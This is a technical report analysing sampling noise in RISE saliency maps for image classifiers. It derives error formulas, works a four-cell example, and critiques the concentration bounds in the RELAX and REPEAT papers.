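# Sampling noise in saliency maps made from random masks

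## How random masks are turned into a saliency map

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a number for its importance to a model's output on that image. Software usually draws the map as a heat map over the image. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, also detects a cow. The saliency map for "cow" is brightest on the one black sheep. They suspect that the training data contained few black sheep, a clue that could help an engineer fix the mistake.

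Many methods for making these maps use the model's internals, such as its gradients (how the output responds to tiny changes in the input or in a layer). People who can only give the model images and see its scores can't use those methods. Brunke, Agrawal and George, who work at Volkswagen, mention car makers that have to validate models bought from suppliers (*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, 2021). A method that needs only inputs and outputs also works on any architecture without new code.

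One can still hide part of the image and see how the score changes. The simplest method slides a patch across the image and records the drop in score at each position. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, points out that removing one feature at a time neglects interactions between features. If the model can recognise a dog from either ear alone, hiding one ear changes the score little, and both ears look unimportant. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) instead hides many random combinations of regions and averages the results. Because the average comes from a sample of masks, a second run with fresh masks gives a somewhat different map for the same image and model.

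### From a small grid to a map

RISE makes one map in five steps.

1. Draw a small grid of h × w cells. Each cell independently gets the value 1 (visible) with probability p, the keep probability, and otherwise 0 (hidden). The grid's size, h × w, is the mask resolution.
2. Enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly from one cell's value to the next. The enlarged grid is one cell taller and one cell wider than the image.
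3. Cut an image-sized piece out of it at a random offset of up to one cell in each direction. This piece is the mask.
4. Multiply the image by the mask, pixel by pixel, run the model on the product, and record its output for the class in question. This number is the masked score.
5. After N masks, multiply each mask by its masked score, add up the results, and divide by N times the mask's average value.

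For a 224 × 224 pixel image and a 7 × 7 grid, each cell is 32 pixels wide and the enlarged grid measures 256 × 256 pixels. The random offset determines which 224 × 224 piece of the enlarged grid becomes the mask. Without the offset, cell borders would fall in the same places in every mask.

The saliency map is a sum of the masks, each weighted by its score. Petsiuk and colleagues explain on their code page that a mask that preserves important parts of the image gets a higher score, and so more weight. A pixel that often appears in high-scoring masks therefore ends up with a high value.

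In symbols, let I be the image, M a random mask, f the model's output for the class, and ⊙ pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The importance of a pixel λ is the average masked score over all the masks that leave it visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(I⊙M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

This is the target map. Computing it exactly would mean running the model on every possible mask, so Petsiuk and colleagues first rewrite it. A mask m contributes to the average for λ only if m(λ) = 1, and for a mask of zeros and ones the factor m(λ) does that selecting by itself:

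S(λ) = (1 / E[M(λ)]) · Σ f(I⊙m) · m(λ) · P[M = m], summed over all masks m

They then replace the full sum with an average over N masks M₁, …, M_N drawn at random:

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σ f(I⊙M_i) · M_i(λ), summed over i = 1, …, N

The sampling noise is the difference between this estimate and the target map. E[M] equals p at every pixel, because interpolation takes weighted averages of cells that are each visible with probability p.

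Interpolation produces values between 0 and 1, so an enlarged mask can leave pixels partly visible. The conditional average in the first formula holds exactly only for masks of zeros and ones. For enlarged masks, the estimate approaches E[f(I⊙M) · M(λ)] / E[M(λ)] as N grows, and this limit is the target map. It is an average of the masked scores, weighted by how visible each mask leaves the pixel.

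Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for not switching each pixel on or off independently. First, slight changes in pixel values can greatly change a model's confidence, and a mask of independent pixels would scatter such changes over the whole image, whereas an enlarged grid adds no sharp edges. Second, they argue that a larger space of masks needs more samples, and independent pixels allow 2^(H×W) masks for an image of H × W pixels. For a 224 × 224 image, that number has more than 15,000 digits, while a 7 × 7 grid has 2^49 patterns, about 560 trillion, before counting the random offsets.

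The main difficulty is probably the small effect of each pixel, not the count alone, since the error of a sampled average depends on both N and how much the averaged quantity varies. One pixel in 50,176 barely changes the score, and its effect would be hard to detect amid the variation caused by all the others. A cell 32 pixels wide can have a larger effect because it can hide an eye or a wheel. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020), which builds on RISE, also supports smooth masks with the intuition that a pixel close to an important pixel is often important too.

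Petsiuk and colleagues used h = w = 7 and p = 0.5 throughout. They chose the number of masks by trial for each model: 4,000 for VGG16, an older classifier, and 8,000 for ResNet50. Each mask requires one forward pass, which is one run of the model on one input. Brunke and colleagues criticize the paper for not explaining these choices, but later work uses the same or similar settings. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise*, part of a library of explanation methods, defaults to 8,000 masks, 7 cells a side and p = 0.5. Xplique, a similar library from the research project DEEL, uses the same grid and keep probability with 4,000 masks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which uses RISE as a control for methods tied to one architecture, uses 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid.

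The Facebook code divides by N but not by E[M], so at p = 0.5 its values are half those of the published formula, but the ranking of pixels is the same. It also sets the random seed to 0 by default, so two runs with default settings draw the same masks and should return the same map. Comparing these maps doesn't measure sampling noise, because both contain the same error.

### What stands in for the hidden parts

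A model needs a full image, so something has to fill the hidden regions. Brunke and colleagues write the general case as M⊙X + (1 − M)⊙A, where X is the image and A is a baseline image that replaces X wherever the mask M is 0. The baseline may be black, grey, white or a blurred copy of the image. It is usually required to be uninformative, meaning that the model should give the class a score near zero when shown the baseline alone.

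RISE multiplies the image by the mask after preprocessing, the rescaling applied to an image before it enters the network. The baseline, meaning the colour of the hidden parts, is therefore whatever colour preprocessing turns into zero, which need not be black. If preprocessing subtracts a mean colour, as it does for the ResNet50 that Brunke and colleagues tested, the hidden parts take on that mean colour.

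### A worked case with four cells

A 2 × 2 grid has only 16 masks, so the target map can be computed by hand. Suppose a photograph has a dog's head in the top left cell (A), its body in the top right (B), and grass in both bottom cells (C and D). Each cell counts as one pixel, the masks are not enlarged or shifted, and p = 0.5, so all 16 masks are equally likely. The scores for "dog" below are invented.

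| Other visible cells | Score with A hidden | Score with A visible |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| B, C | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B, D | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C, D | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B, C, D | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The exact value for A is the mean of the right-hand column, 6.2 / 8 = 0.775. The eight scores from masks that show B add up to 4.6, so its value is 4.6 / 8 = 0.575. C and D each come to 3.8 / 8 = 0.475. The head matters most, followed by the body, and the two patches of grass tie.

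Suppose a run draws only four masks, which show A and C (score 0.6); B, C and D (0.3); A, B and C (0.9); and B and D (0.2). With N = 4 and E[M] = 0.5, the estimate for a cell is the sum of the scores of the masks that show it, divided by 2. For C, this is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.90. Another run might draw masks that show A and B (0.9); A and D (0.6); C and D (0.1); and no cells (0.0).

| Cell | Exact map | First run | Second run |
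|---|---|---|---|
| A (head) | 0.775 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B (body) | 0.575 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| C (grass) | 0.475 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| D (grass) | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The two runs use the same model and image. In the first, a patch of grass ranks above the dog's head. In the second, the same patch ranks last, with almost no saliency.

Part of the first run's error is coverage error, the sampling noise that arises because some pixels happen to be visible in more masks than others. Cell C was visible in three of the four masks, but the formula divides as if every cell had been visible in exactly two. Dividing C's total by three instead gives 0.60, which puts A, visible in two masks, back on top with 0.75. The correction does not remove the rest of the noise. D is still 0.25 instead of the exact 0.475, because the two masks that showed it happened to score low.

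Even in the exact map, each patch of grass gets 0.475 although it contributes almost nothing. The mean score across all 16 masks is 0.45, and a cell that made no difference would get exactly that value. Covert and colleagues explain why by comparing RISE with the Banzhaf value, a measure of a player's contribution in cooperative game theory. The Banzhaf value is the mean score with a feature visible minus the mean score with it hidden, and RISE omits the second term. Here the Banzhaf values are 0.65 for the head, 0.25 for the body and 0.05 for each patch of grass. At p = 0.5, exact maps made from zero-one masks always rank the cells in the same order as the Banzhaf values, but a RISE value alone is a poor guide to how much a region contributed.

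### Scoring a map

The true saliency map of a real photograph is unknown, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two tests that need no human judgement.

The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's output against the fraction of pixels removed. The procedure starts with the full image and removes pixels, from most to least important, by setting them to a constant value. The model runs again after each step. If the map correctly identifies the pixels the model relies on, the output drops sharply early on and the area is small, so a lower score is better.

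For the insertion score, pixels are added back in the same order to a heavily blurred copy of the image, and a higher score is better. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred copy because shapes pasted onto a blank canvas can create spurious evidence. For example, a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. For deletion, they kept the constant value because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

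On the four-cell photograph, with the hidden state as the baseline for both tests, the deletion test with the exact map removes A, then B, then the grass. The model's output goes 1.0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0, and the deletion score, which is the area under straight lines joining those points, is 0.225. The first run's map puts C before A, and its deletion score is 0.40. The insertion scores are 0.725 for the exact map and 0.50 for the first run. The second run's map gets the same two scores as the exact map, although its value for C is off by more than 0.4. Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so a map's values can be far from their targets without worsening its scores.

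The pointing game does use human judgement. People draw a box around each object, and a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the box for the class it explains. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over the object categories. If the box covers cells A and B, the second run above is a hit and the first is a miss. Petsiuk and colleagues report pointing results but warn against relying on the test. A model may recognise a car partly by the road under it, and a map that correctly peaks on the road then scores a miss.

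### Noise in the estimate, faults in the target

A saliency map can be unreliable because it is far from its target, the average over all possible masks, or because the target itself is a poor explanation of the model's output. Covert and colleagues similarly separate a method's objective from the approximation that makes it practical to compute. Increasing the number of masks, N, only helps bring the map closer to its target. If the target is misleading, the map will be less noisy but still misleading.

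The choice of baseline image can substantially distort the target. Brunke and colleagues made RISE maps with five baselines (black, grey, white, a blurred copy of the image, and the original method's colour, which becomes zero after preprocessing), using 16,384 masks for each. They kept only images on which independent runs agreed to within a set distance, so sampling noise is an unlikely cause of large differences. In the examples they show, the maps still changed with the baseline. The choice of baseline affected how many people were highlighted in one photograph, and moved the emphasis from a bird's left wing to its feet in another.

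A related worry is that half-hidden photographs look unlike anything in the training data, so the model's scores on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary ones. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) proposes a variant, RISE⁺, that also scores how normal each masked image looks and uses both this score and the model's to weight the mask. This weighting changes the quantity that the saliency map estimates, regardless of how many masks are used.

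Mask resolution and keep probability also help define the target, because they determine which masks the average is taken over. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the distribution of perturbations among the choices that define "importance", and argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. A user who moves from a 7 × 7 to an 11 × 11 grid changes both the target and the sampling noise, and cannot tell from one map at each grid size which change caused a difference between the maps.

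The tests described above do not separate sampling noise from flaws in the target either. A poor deletion score may come from too few masks or from a target that ranks the pixels badly, and it also depends on the baseline used in the test. When Brunke and colleagues compared a RISE map with one from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients inside the network, changing the baseline of a deletion-type test reversed which map scored better on some images. Petsiuk and colleagues show failure cases in which background noise remains in the map, and attribute it only "in part" to sampling. Repeating the run with new random masks isolates the sampling noise. The image, model, baseline and mask settings stay fixed, so the target does too, and any difference between the maps comes from sampling.

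## What theory says about the size of the error

A RISE map is an average of independent random terms, one for each mask, so ordinary statistics can predict the likely size of its error. Petsiuk and colleagues give the estimate but no formula for its error. The derivation below and the calculations based on it are original to this report.

### The variance at one pixel

Suppose the masks contain only zeros and ones. For a given pixel, let Y be the masked score and B the mask's value at that pixel, so that B = 1 with probability p. The target value S is the mean of Y over the masks that show the pixel, and σ₁² is the variance of Y over those masks. The estimate Ŝ is the mean of YB/p over N masks.

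1. The mean of one term is E[YB]/p = S, because a mask that hides the pixel contributes zero. The estimate is therefore right on average.
2. The mean of the squared term is E[Y²B]/p², since B² = B. This equals (σ₁² + S²)/p.
3. Subtracting the squared mean, S², leaves the variance of one term: σ₁²/p + S²(1 − p)/p.

The masks are independent, so averaging N terms divides this variance by N:

Var(Ŝ) = (1/N) · [ σ₁²/p + S²(1 − p)/p ]

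The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the target. It is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many masks.

The term σ₁²/p is the score spread, which arises because the masks that show the pixel hide different parts of the rest of the image and so get different scores. The term S²(1 − p)/p is the coverage error, which would remain even if all those masks got the same score.

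Suppose S = 0.9, σ₁ = 0.1, p = 0.5 and N = 8,000. The score spread is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and the coverage term is 0.81. Dividing their sum by 8,000 gives a variance of about 0.000104, and so a standard error of about 0.010. Coverage error makes up 98% of the variance.

Counting the masks gives the same answer. In 8,000 masks, a pixel is visible 4,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 45, or 1.1%. The estimate always divides by 4,000 instead of the actual count, so when the count is one standard deviation from the average, the estimate is off by 1.1%, which is 0.010 for a value of 0.9.

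Dividing each pixel's total by its actual coverage instead (coverage normalisation, discussed in a later section) removes that term. The estimate is then the mean of about 4,000 scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its standard error is 0.1/√4,000, or about 0.0016. The plain estimate would need about 41 times as many masks to reach the same standard error.

The balance depends on how high the scores are and how much they vary:

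| Mean score when visible (S) | Standard deviation (σ₁) | Share of variance from coverage | Standard error, plain | Standard error, coverage-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 98% | 0.0102 | 0.0016 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 58% | 0.0073 | 0.0047 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 33% | 0.0019 | 0.0016 |

All three rows use 8,000 masks and p = 0.5. Coverage error matters most when the model stays confident under almost any mask. It is proportional to S, so adding 0.3 to every masked score would increase the error without changing the differences between pixels in the target map.

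The keep probability p enters the formula through the factor (1 − p)/p, which is 1 at p = 0.5, 3 at p = 0.25 and 9 at p = 0.1. But S and σ₁ also change when masks hide more of the image, so the formula alone does not determine the best value of p.

We can check the formula on the four-cell photograph from the previous section. For the patch of grass C, the eight scores with C visible have mean 0.475 and variance 0.124, so the formula gives a standard error of 0.34 with four masks. The two runs estimated C's saliency as 0.90 and 0.05. Each is 0.425 from the exact value, or about one and a quarter standard errors, which is an ordinary error for so few masks.

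### How large an error is too large

A saliency map is useful for the differences between its values, so an error of 0.010 can matter even when the values are near 0.9. For zero-one masks with independent cells and p = 0.5, the squared differences between each cell's value and the mean masked score cannot add up to more than the variance of the masked scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and ten cells matter equally, each cell's value can differ from the mean by at most 0.1/√10, or about 0.032. The plain estimate's standard error of 0.010 is then nearly a third of the largest possible difference from the mean.

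The difference between two cells is slightly noisier than the estimate for one, because separate cells have independent coverage. Suppose two cells have the same target of 0.9, and the masked scores, again with a standard deviation of 0.1, do not depend on whether either cell is visible. Masks that show both cells or neither add nothing to the difference between their estimates, but masks that show only one change it. After 8,000 masks, the difference has a standard error of about 0.014, or about 0.0016 with coverage normalisation. If one patch is brighter than another by 0.02 on the plain map, that is therefore only weak evidence of a real difference.

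### What smooth enlargement changes

RISE's actual masks blend neighbouring cells, which makes the mask values vary less. Along one axis, a pixel lies some fraction u of the way from one cell centre to the next, and its value combines the two cells with weights 1 − u and u. Blending therefore multiplies the variance of a single cell by (1 − u)² + u². The random offset makes all values of u about equally likely, so this factor averages 2/3. Blending along both axes reduces the variance to 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of a single cell's.

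At p = 0.5 the coverage factor therefore falls from 1 to about 4/9, except near the edges of the image, where each pixel blends fewer neighbouring cells. If the scores hardly vary, the standard error in the worked example drops from 0.010 to about 0.0067. Coverage error is still the main part of the total error.

The split into two terms is exact only for zero-one masks. With partly visible pixels, B² no longer equals B, and a cross term appears. This term depends on whether scores are higher when the pixel is fully visible than when it is half visible. Enlargement also blurs the target map, so part of the noise reduction comes with a loss of detail.

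### Why finer masks need more samples

Smaller cells require more samples because each cell has a smaller effect, and a simple model shows how fast the required number grows as cells shrink. The number of possible masks does not appear in the variance formula.

Assume that:

- the masks are zero-one grids, neither enlarged nor shifted;
- the object covers k cells, and each visible one adds the same amount a to the score;
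- cells outside the object add nothing, and cells do not interact.

When an object cell is visible, the mean score is higher than when a background cell is visible by a(1 − p). This difference is the signal. For the noise, take the standard error at a background cell. The mean score there is S = akp and the variance is σ₁² = ka²p(1 − p), so the variance formula gives:

Var(Ŝ) = (1/N) · a²(1 − p) · (k + pk²)

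Coverage normalisation removes the pk² part. If the signal is to be z times the noise, solving for N gives:

- with coverage normalisation, N = z² · k / (1 − p)
- without it, N = z² · (k + pk²) / (1 − p)

The amount a cancels out. If the grid becomes finer while the object stays the same size, k grows, each cell holds a smaller share of the evidence, and the signal shrinks in proportion. The score spread shrinks more slowly, and the coverage error doesn't shrink, because the mean score stays about the same.

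For an object that covers 12 of the 49 cells in a 7 × 7 grid, with p = 0.5 and a signal three times the noise, the required numbers of masks are:

| Grid | Object cells (k) | Masks, coverage-normalised | Masks, plain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 12 | 216 | 1,512 |
| 14 × 14 | 48 | 864 | 21,600 |
| 28 × 28 | 192 | 3,456 | 335,232 |
| 224 × 224 (single pixels) | 12,288 | 221,184 | about 1.36 billion |

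Halving the width of the cells multiplies k by four. The normalised estimate then needs four times as many masks, and the plain estimate needs about fourteen to sixteen times as many. In this model, 8,000 masks are ample on a 7 × 7 grid but too few for the plain estimate on a 14 × 14 grid. If each pixel is masked independently, the plain estimate needs impractically many masks, and the normalised estimate still needs a large number.

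Real classifiers break the assumptions, which can raise or lower the required N. A score may level off once half the object is visible, so that each further cell adds little signal while S, and therefore the coverage error, stays high. A model may also need to see several parts at once, so that most masks give a score near zero and only a few are informative. If the score instead depends on a detail small enough to fit in one cell of either grid, k stays at 1 when the grid becomes finer, and the required N does not grow. The growth rates k and k + pk² are therefore best read as a guide for large objects with many informative parts.

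### A guarantee from the range of the scores

The variance formula depends on S and σ₁, which are unknown until the model has run. A concentration bound requires only the range of possible scores.

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, derived such a bound for a relative of RISE. RELAX explains representations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes from an image before any class scores. It uses RISE's masks but replaces the class score with the cosine similarity s, which is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for the masked image and the full image. For the networks they consider, s lies between 0 and 1 because the vectors contain no negative numbers. The importance of a pixel is R = E[s · M], the average of similarity times mask value. Unlike RISE, RELAX does not divide by E[M].

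Their theorem gives the number of masks that keeps the error at one pixel below t with probability at least 1 − δ:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

The theorem follows from McDiarmid's inequality, a general result about functions of independent random inputs. Each mask adds s · M/N, a value between 0 and 1/N, to the average, so replacing one mask with another changes the average by at most 1/N. The inequality then implies that the chance of an error of t or more is at most 2 · exp(−2Nt²). For plain averages like this one, the result is also known as Hoeffding's inequality. Setting the bound equal to δ and solving for N gives the theorem.

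Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks in all their experiments and wrote that this ensures an error below 0.01 with probability 0.99. However, with N = 3,000 and δ = 0.01, their own formula gives an error bound of t = √(5.298/6,000), or about 0.030. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 with the same probability would take about 26,500 masks under this formula. At 3,000 masks and t = 0.01, the bound on the probability of a larger error is 2 · exp(−0.6), or about 1.10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2023) repeat the claim unchanged in the journal version of *RELAX*.

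The real error may still be near the claimed size. Wickstrøm and colleagues measured it on ten photographs, using averages over ten runs of 10,000 masks in place of the exact values. They found that it was far below the bound. They attribute the gap to the bound's assumption that a similarity can fall to 0, which rarely happens because a mask never hides the whole image.

Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for terms that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, which have a variance of 0.25. If the similarity stays near 0.7, the variance formula gives only about 0.054 for smooth masks at p = 0.5. The standard error at 3,000 masks is then about 0.004, and 99% of errors should be smaller than about 0.011. The claim of 0.01 is therefore roughly plausible for such a network, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

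The theorem also covers only the plain average, while the experiments use a running average that divides by each pixel's actual visibility. The running average estimates a different quantity, R/E[M], so it needs its own bound.

### The same guarantee for RISE

RISE divides by p, so for a model whose scores lie between 0 and 1, each term f · M/p lies between 0 and 1/p. The range is 1/p times as wide as in RELAX, and the bound depends on the square of the range:

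N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2p²t²)

At p = 0.5, RISE needs four times as many masks as RELAX for the same absolute error. With coverage normalisation and zero-one masks, the inequality applies only to the masks that show the pixel, about Np of them, so the factor 1/p² becomes 1/p. These results do not apply to raw network outputs without an upper limit, which some users explain instead of probabilities.

The guarantee so far concerns one pixel chosen in advance, whereas a person looking at a heat map scans all of it and notices the extremes. A simple way to cover K values at once is to allow each of them a failure probability of δ/K. The chance that at least one fails is then at most δ, and the formula becomes N ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2p²t²). For the plain estimate at p = 0.5 and 99% confidence:

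| Values covered | Masks for errors below 0.01 | Error guaranteed by 8,000 masks |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | about 106,000 | 0.036 |
| 49 cells of an unshifted grid | about 184,000 | 0.048 |
| All 50,176 pixels | about 322,000 | 0.063 |

Bounding the error across the whole image takes only about three times as many masks as bounding it at one pixel, because the required number grows with the logarithm of K. Neighbouring pixels also have nearly the same mask values, so the number actually needed is probably lower.

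The guarantees for RISE are only moderately loose. In the worked example with S = 0.9, the standard error is 0.010, so 99% of errors at that pixel are smaller than about 0.026, while the guarantee for one pixel is 0.036. The gap is wider for pixels with low scores or when the masks are smooth.

### A tighter bound from observed scores

If masked scores never come near 0 or 1 in practice, a bound that assumes they might is wasteful. Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024), in *REPEAT*, measured the range. They took 1,000 photographs, made 1,000 masked copies of each, and compared the representations from a small network, ResNet18. The lowest similarity was a = 0.5 and the highest was b = 0.84. Their theorem multiplies the old requirement by the width of this range:

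N ≥ (b − a) · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

They asked for an error of 0.035 with probability 0.95 and reported that this takes 1,258 masks. The printed formula gives about 512.

The proof also uses the wrong range. It takes the range of the similarity s, but the averaged terms are s · M, and a mask value M can be 0. The terms therefore range from 0 to b, however high the lowest similarity is. Starting the range at 0 and squaring its width, as McDiarmid's inequality requires, gives N ≥ b² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²), or about 1,063 masks. The reported 1,258 would be enough after all, though not for the reason given. The same applies to the paper's final choice of about 1,000 masks with a permitted error of 0.04, for which the corrected formula gives about 814.

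The correction removes most of the predicted saving. A lower bound of 0.5 on the similarity scores does not reduce the error of the plain average, because each mask that hides a pixel still adds a zero to that pixel's average. The bound would help an estimate that divides by each pixel's actual coverage, because the zeros drop out and the error depends only on the spread among the scores.

An observed range is also less reliable than one that follows from the definition of the score. The highest similarity in one collection of photographs, measured with one network, may be exceeded by the next photograph or with a different network. For class probabilities, the observed range may be hardly narrower than the full range from 0 to 1, since a confident classifier can score near 1 when a mask leaves the object visible and near 0 when it doesn't.

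### A map of spread is not a map of error

RELAX also produces an uncertainty map, but this map does not measure the error in the saliency map that comes from using too few masks.

The preprint defines a pixel's uncertainty as the variance of s · M over masks. The journal version defines it as the average of (s − R̄)² · M, where R̄ is the estimated importance. Both describe how much individual masks differ. Using more masks makes this number more precise but not smaller, just as measuring more people doesn't reduce the spread of human heights. The standard error of the map does shrink as the number of masks grows.

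The code that Wickstrøm and colleagues used for their experiments computes the uncertainty as a variance of the similarities, weighted by the mask values. For zero-one masks, this estimates σ₁², the variance of the scores when the pixel is visible. With σ₁ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the uncertainty is about 0.01 after both 8,000 and 800,000 masks, while the standard error of the coverage-normalised map falls from 0.0016 to 0.00016.

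The standard error of a pixel's coverage-normalised value can be estimated from its uncertainty value. The estimate is the square root of the ratio between the uncertainty value and the pixel's total visibility, which is about Np. This applies to zero-one masks. For smooth masks, the estimate is somewhat too large, and therefore conservative. The calculation needs no extra forward passes.

The spread also tends to be lowest where the image matters most. In the four-cell photograph, scores with the dog's head visible have a standard deviation of 0.16. The standard deviation is 0.35 for each patch of grass and also for the body, the second most important cell, because those scores still depend heavily on whether the head is hidden. In a photograph of two birds from Wickstrøm and colleagues, the uncertainty is low on the front bird, slightly higher on the one behind and higher still in the rest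 of the image. A single dominant object would produce this pattern even with an unlimited number of masks.

This affects U-RELAX, a variant that sets a pixel's importance to zero when its uncertainty exceeds the median for the image. In the bird photograph, it removes the bird in the background. The filter raised a score for faithfulness to the model on two of three networks and lowered it on the third, so it may be useful for some purposes. It identifies pixels whose values would change in a new run only to the extent that a large spread also means a larger standard error.

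### Asking whether a pixel is certainly important

REPEAT starts from a similar criticism of spread. Wickstrøm and colleagues give the example of a map on which any value above 2 counts as important. One pixel has the value 5.6 ± 0.1 and another 5.6 ± 1.2. The second value is less precise, but both are well above 2, so a user can be confident that both pixels are important.

The method runs RELAX ten times on the same image with fresh masks. In each run, it marks a pixel as important if its value is at least the map's mean. Wickstrøm and colleagues found that the mean did slightly better overall than three other standard ways of choosing a threshold. They treat a pixel's ten yes-or-no results as draws of a random variable that equals 1 with probability q. (They write p, but in RISE p is the keep probability.) The pixel's uncertainty is q(1 − q), which is 0 when all ten runs give the same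 result and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half of them mark the pixel as important.

The frequency of yes depends on sampling noise, unlike RELAX's uncertainty map. As the number of masks per run grows, the maps converge, and any pixel whose target value differs from the threshold eventually falls on the same side of it in every run. The frequency therefore depends on the number of masks as well as on the model and the image. Wickstrøm and colleagues used fewer masks per run partly to make the ten maps differ more, which makes pixels near the threshold look less certain.

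The frequency with which a pixel crosses the threshold also describes a single run of about 1,000 masks. Averaging the ten maps uses all 10,000 masks and cuts the standard error by a factor of √10, about 3.2. A pixel that crosses the threshold in six of ten runs may be well above it in the averaged map, or still too close to it to tell which side the true value is on.

Ten repeats give a coarse estimate of q. If a pixel passes in all ten, the true probability q could still be as low as 0.74 at the 95% confidence level, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. For a pixel with q = 0.5, the observed fraction has a standard error of 0.16.

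The published formula counts each yes as the pixel's value divided by the highest value in that run's map, rather than as 1. A pixel that passes in all ten runs at half the maximum therefore gets q = 0.5 and the highest possible uncertainty, even though the runs agree completely. The effect is probably mild with RELAX, where even unimportant pixels have fairly high values and the weights of important ones may stay close to 1. For a base method with a wider range of values, the plain fraction of yes results would be a safer measure of agreement.

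Wickstrøm and colleagues tested the uncertainty maps mainly on other tasks, such as telling ordinary photographs from satellite images. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, REPEAT scored 1.000 with a ResNet50, while RELAX scored 0.000 because it assigned lower uncertainty to the unfamiliar images. REPEAT scored only 0.001 when the network was a vision transformer instead of a ResNet50 and the unfamiliar images were small pictures of clothing. These tests don't measure whether a pixel that REPEAT marks as certain would still be marked as certain in a new run.

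One of their side experiments comes closer. They measured robustness, roughly how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, for 10, 20 and 30 repeats. The scores were 0.21, 0.14 and 0.12, where lower is better. If sampling noise alone caused the changes, the scores should fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of repeats, from 0.21 to 0.15 and 0.12. The match suggests that much of the apparent sensitivity to the image came from the random masks.

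## What repeated runs on the same image show

Petsiuk and colleagues ran their evaluation of RISE three times, with new masks each time, and reported the mean and standard deviation. They computed the deletion and insertion scores on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For the pointing game, they used two other collections, PASCAL VOC and MSCOCO.

| Test | Network | RISE, three runs | Best other method |
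|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | ResNet50 | 0.1076 ± 0.0005 | 0.1217 (LIME) |
| Deletion | VGG16 | 0.0980 ± 0.0025 | 0.1014 (LIME) |
| Insertion (higher is better) | ResNet50 | 0.7267 ± 0.0006 | 0.6940 (LIME) |
| Insertion | VGG16 | 0.6663 ± 0.0014 | 0.6167 (LIME) |
| Pointing game, VOC (%) | ResNet50 | 88.94 ± 0.61 | 90.60 (CAM) |
| Pointing game, VOC (%) | VGG16 | 87.33 ± 0.49 | 80.00 (c-MWP) |
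| Pointing game, MSCOCO (%) | ResNet50 | 55.58 ± 0.51 | 58.4 (CAM) |
| Pointing game, MSCOCO (%) | VGG16 | 50.71 ± 0.10 | 49.60 (c-MWP) |

LIME also hides random parts of an image, but it hides whole patches of similar pixels and fits a linear model to the scores. CAM and c-MWP use the network's internals.

Petsiuk and colleagues take the low deviations in the pointing game as a sign that RISE is robust to the randomness of the masks. The claim holds for most of these comparisons. On ResNet50, RISE's deletion score is better than LIME's by 0.0141, which is 28 times the standard deviation between runs, so RISE would almost certainly still lead with another draw of masks. The deletion result on VGG16 is less secure, because RISE leads LIME by 0.0034, only 1.4 times the deviation, and roughly one run in ten would put RISE behind. Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well,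 so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the published one.

### Steady averages and unsteady maps

All of these figures are averages over thousands of images, so errors that differ from image to image tend to cancel. If the errors on 50,000 photographs (the size of the ImageNet validation set) are independent, the deviation of the mean is 1/√50,000, or about 1/224, of the deviation for a single photograph. A deviation of 0.0005 in the mean is then compatible with deletion scores that typically vary by 0.11 between runs on the same image, which is more than the average score.

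That figure is probably too high. The same calculation for VGG16 gives a swing of 0.56 per image, which is impossible because a score between 0 and 1 that averages 0.098 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.30. Either the test used far fewer than 50,000 images, or the errors on different images were related, as they would be if each run used the same set of masks for every photograph. In both cases the typical swing per image is smaller than calculated, but the published deviations aren't enough to work out how much smaller.

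The pointing game can hide changes in the same way. If 5% of the maps change from a hit to a miss between two runs and another 5% change from a miss to a hit, the accuracy stays the same, although the highest point has moved into or out of the box in 10% of the maps.

Deletion scores are also insensitive to noise in the background. Once the procedure has removed the object, the model's output is close to zero and the order of the remaining pixels hardly matters. On the four-cell photograph, swapping the two patches of grass leaves the deletion score unchanged at 0.225. In practice, background noise seems to persist longest. *FreqRISE* (2024), which applies random masks to the frequencies in a signal, used 10,000 masks for a set of audio recordings. The method still found the relevant frequencies with fewer masks, but it needed more masks to clear away the irrelevant ones.

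Petsiuk and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their own results, where RISE sometimes gives noisy maps because of the sampling, especially when an image contains objects of different sizes. Two noisy maps from the failure cases mentioned earlier still highlight the more important features, so they can have good deletion scores.

### Three sets of 32,768 masks

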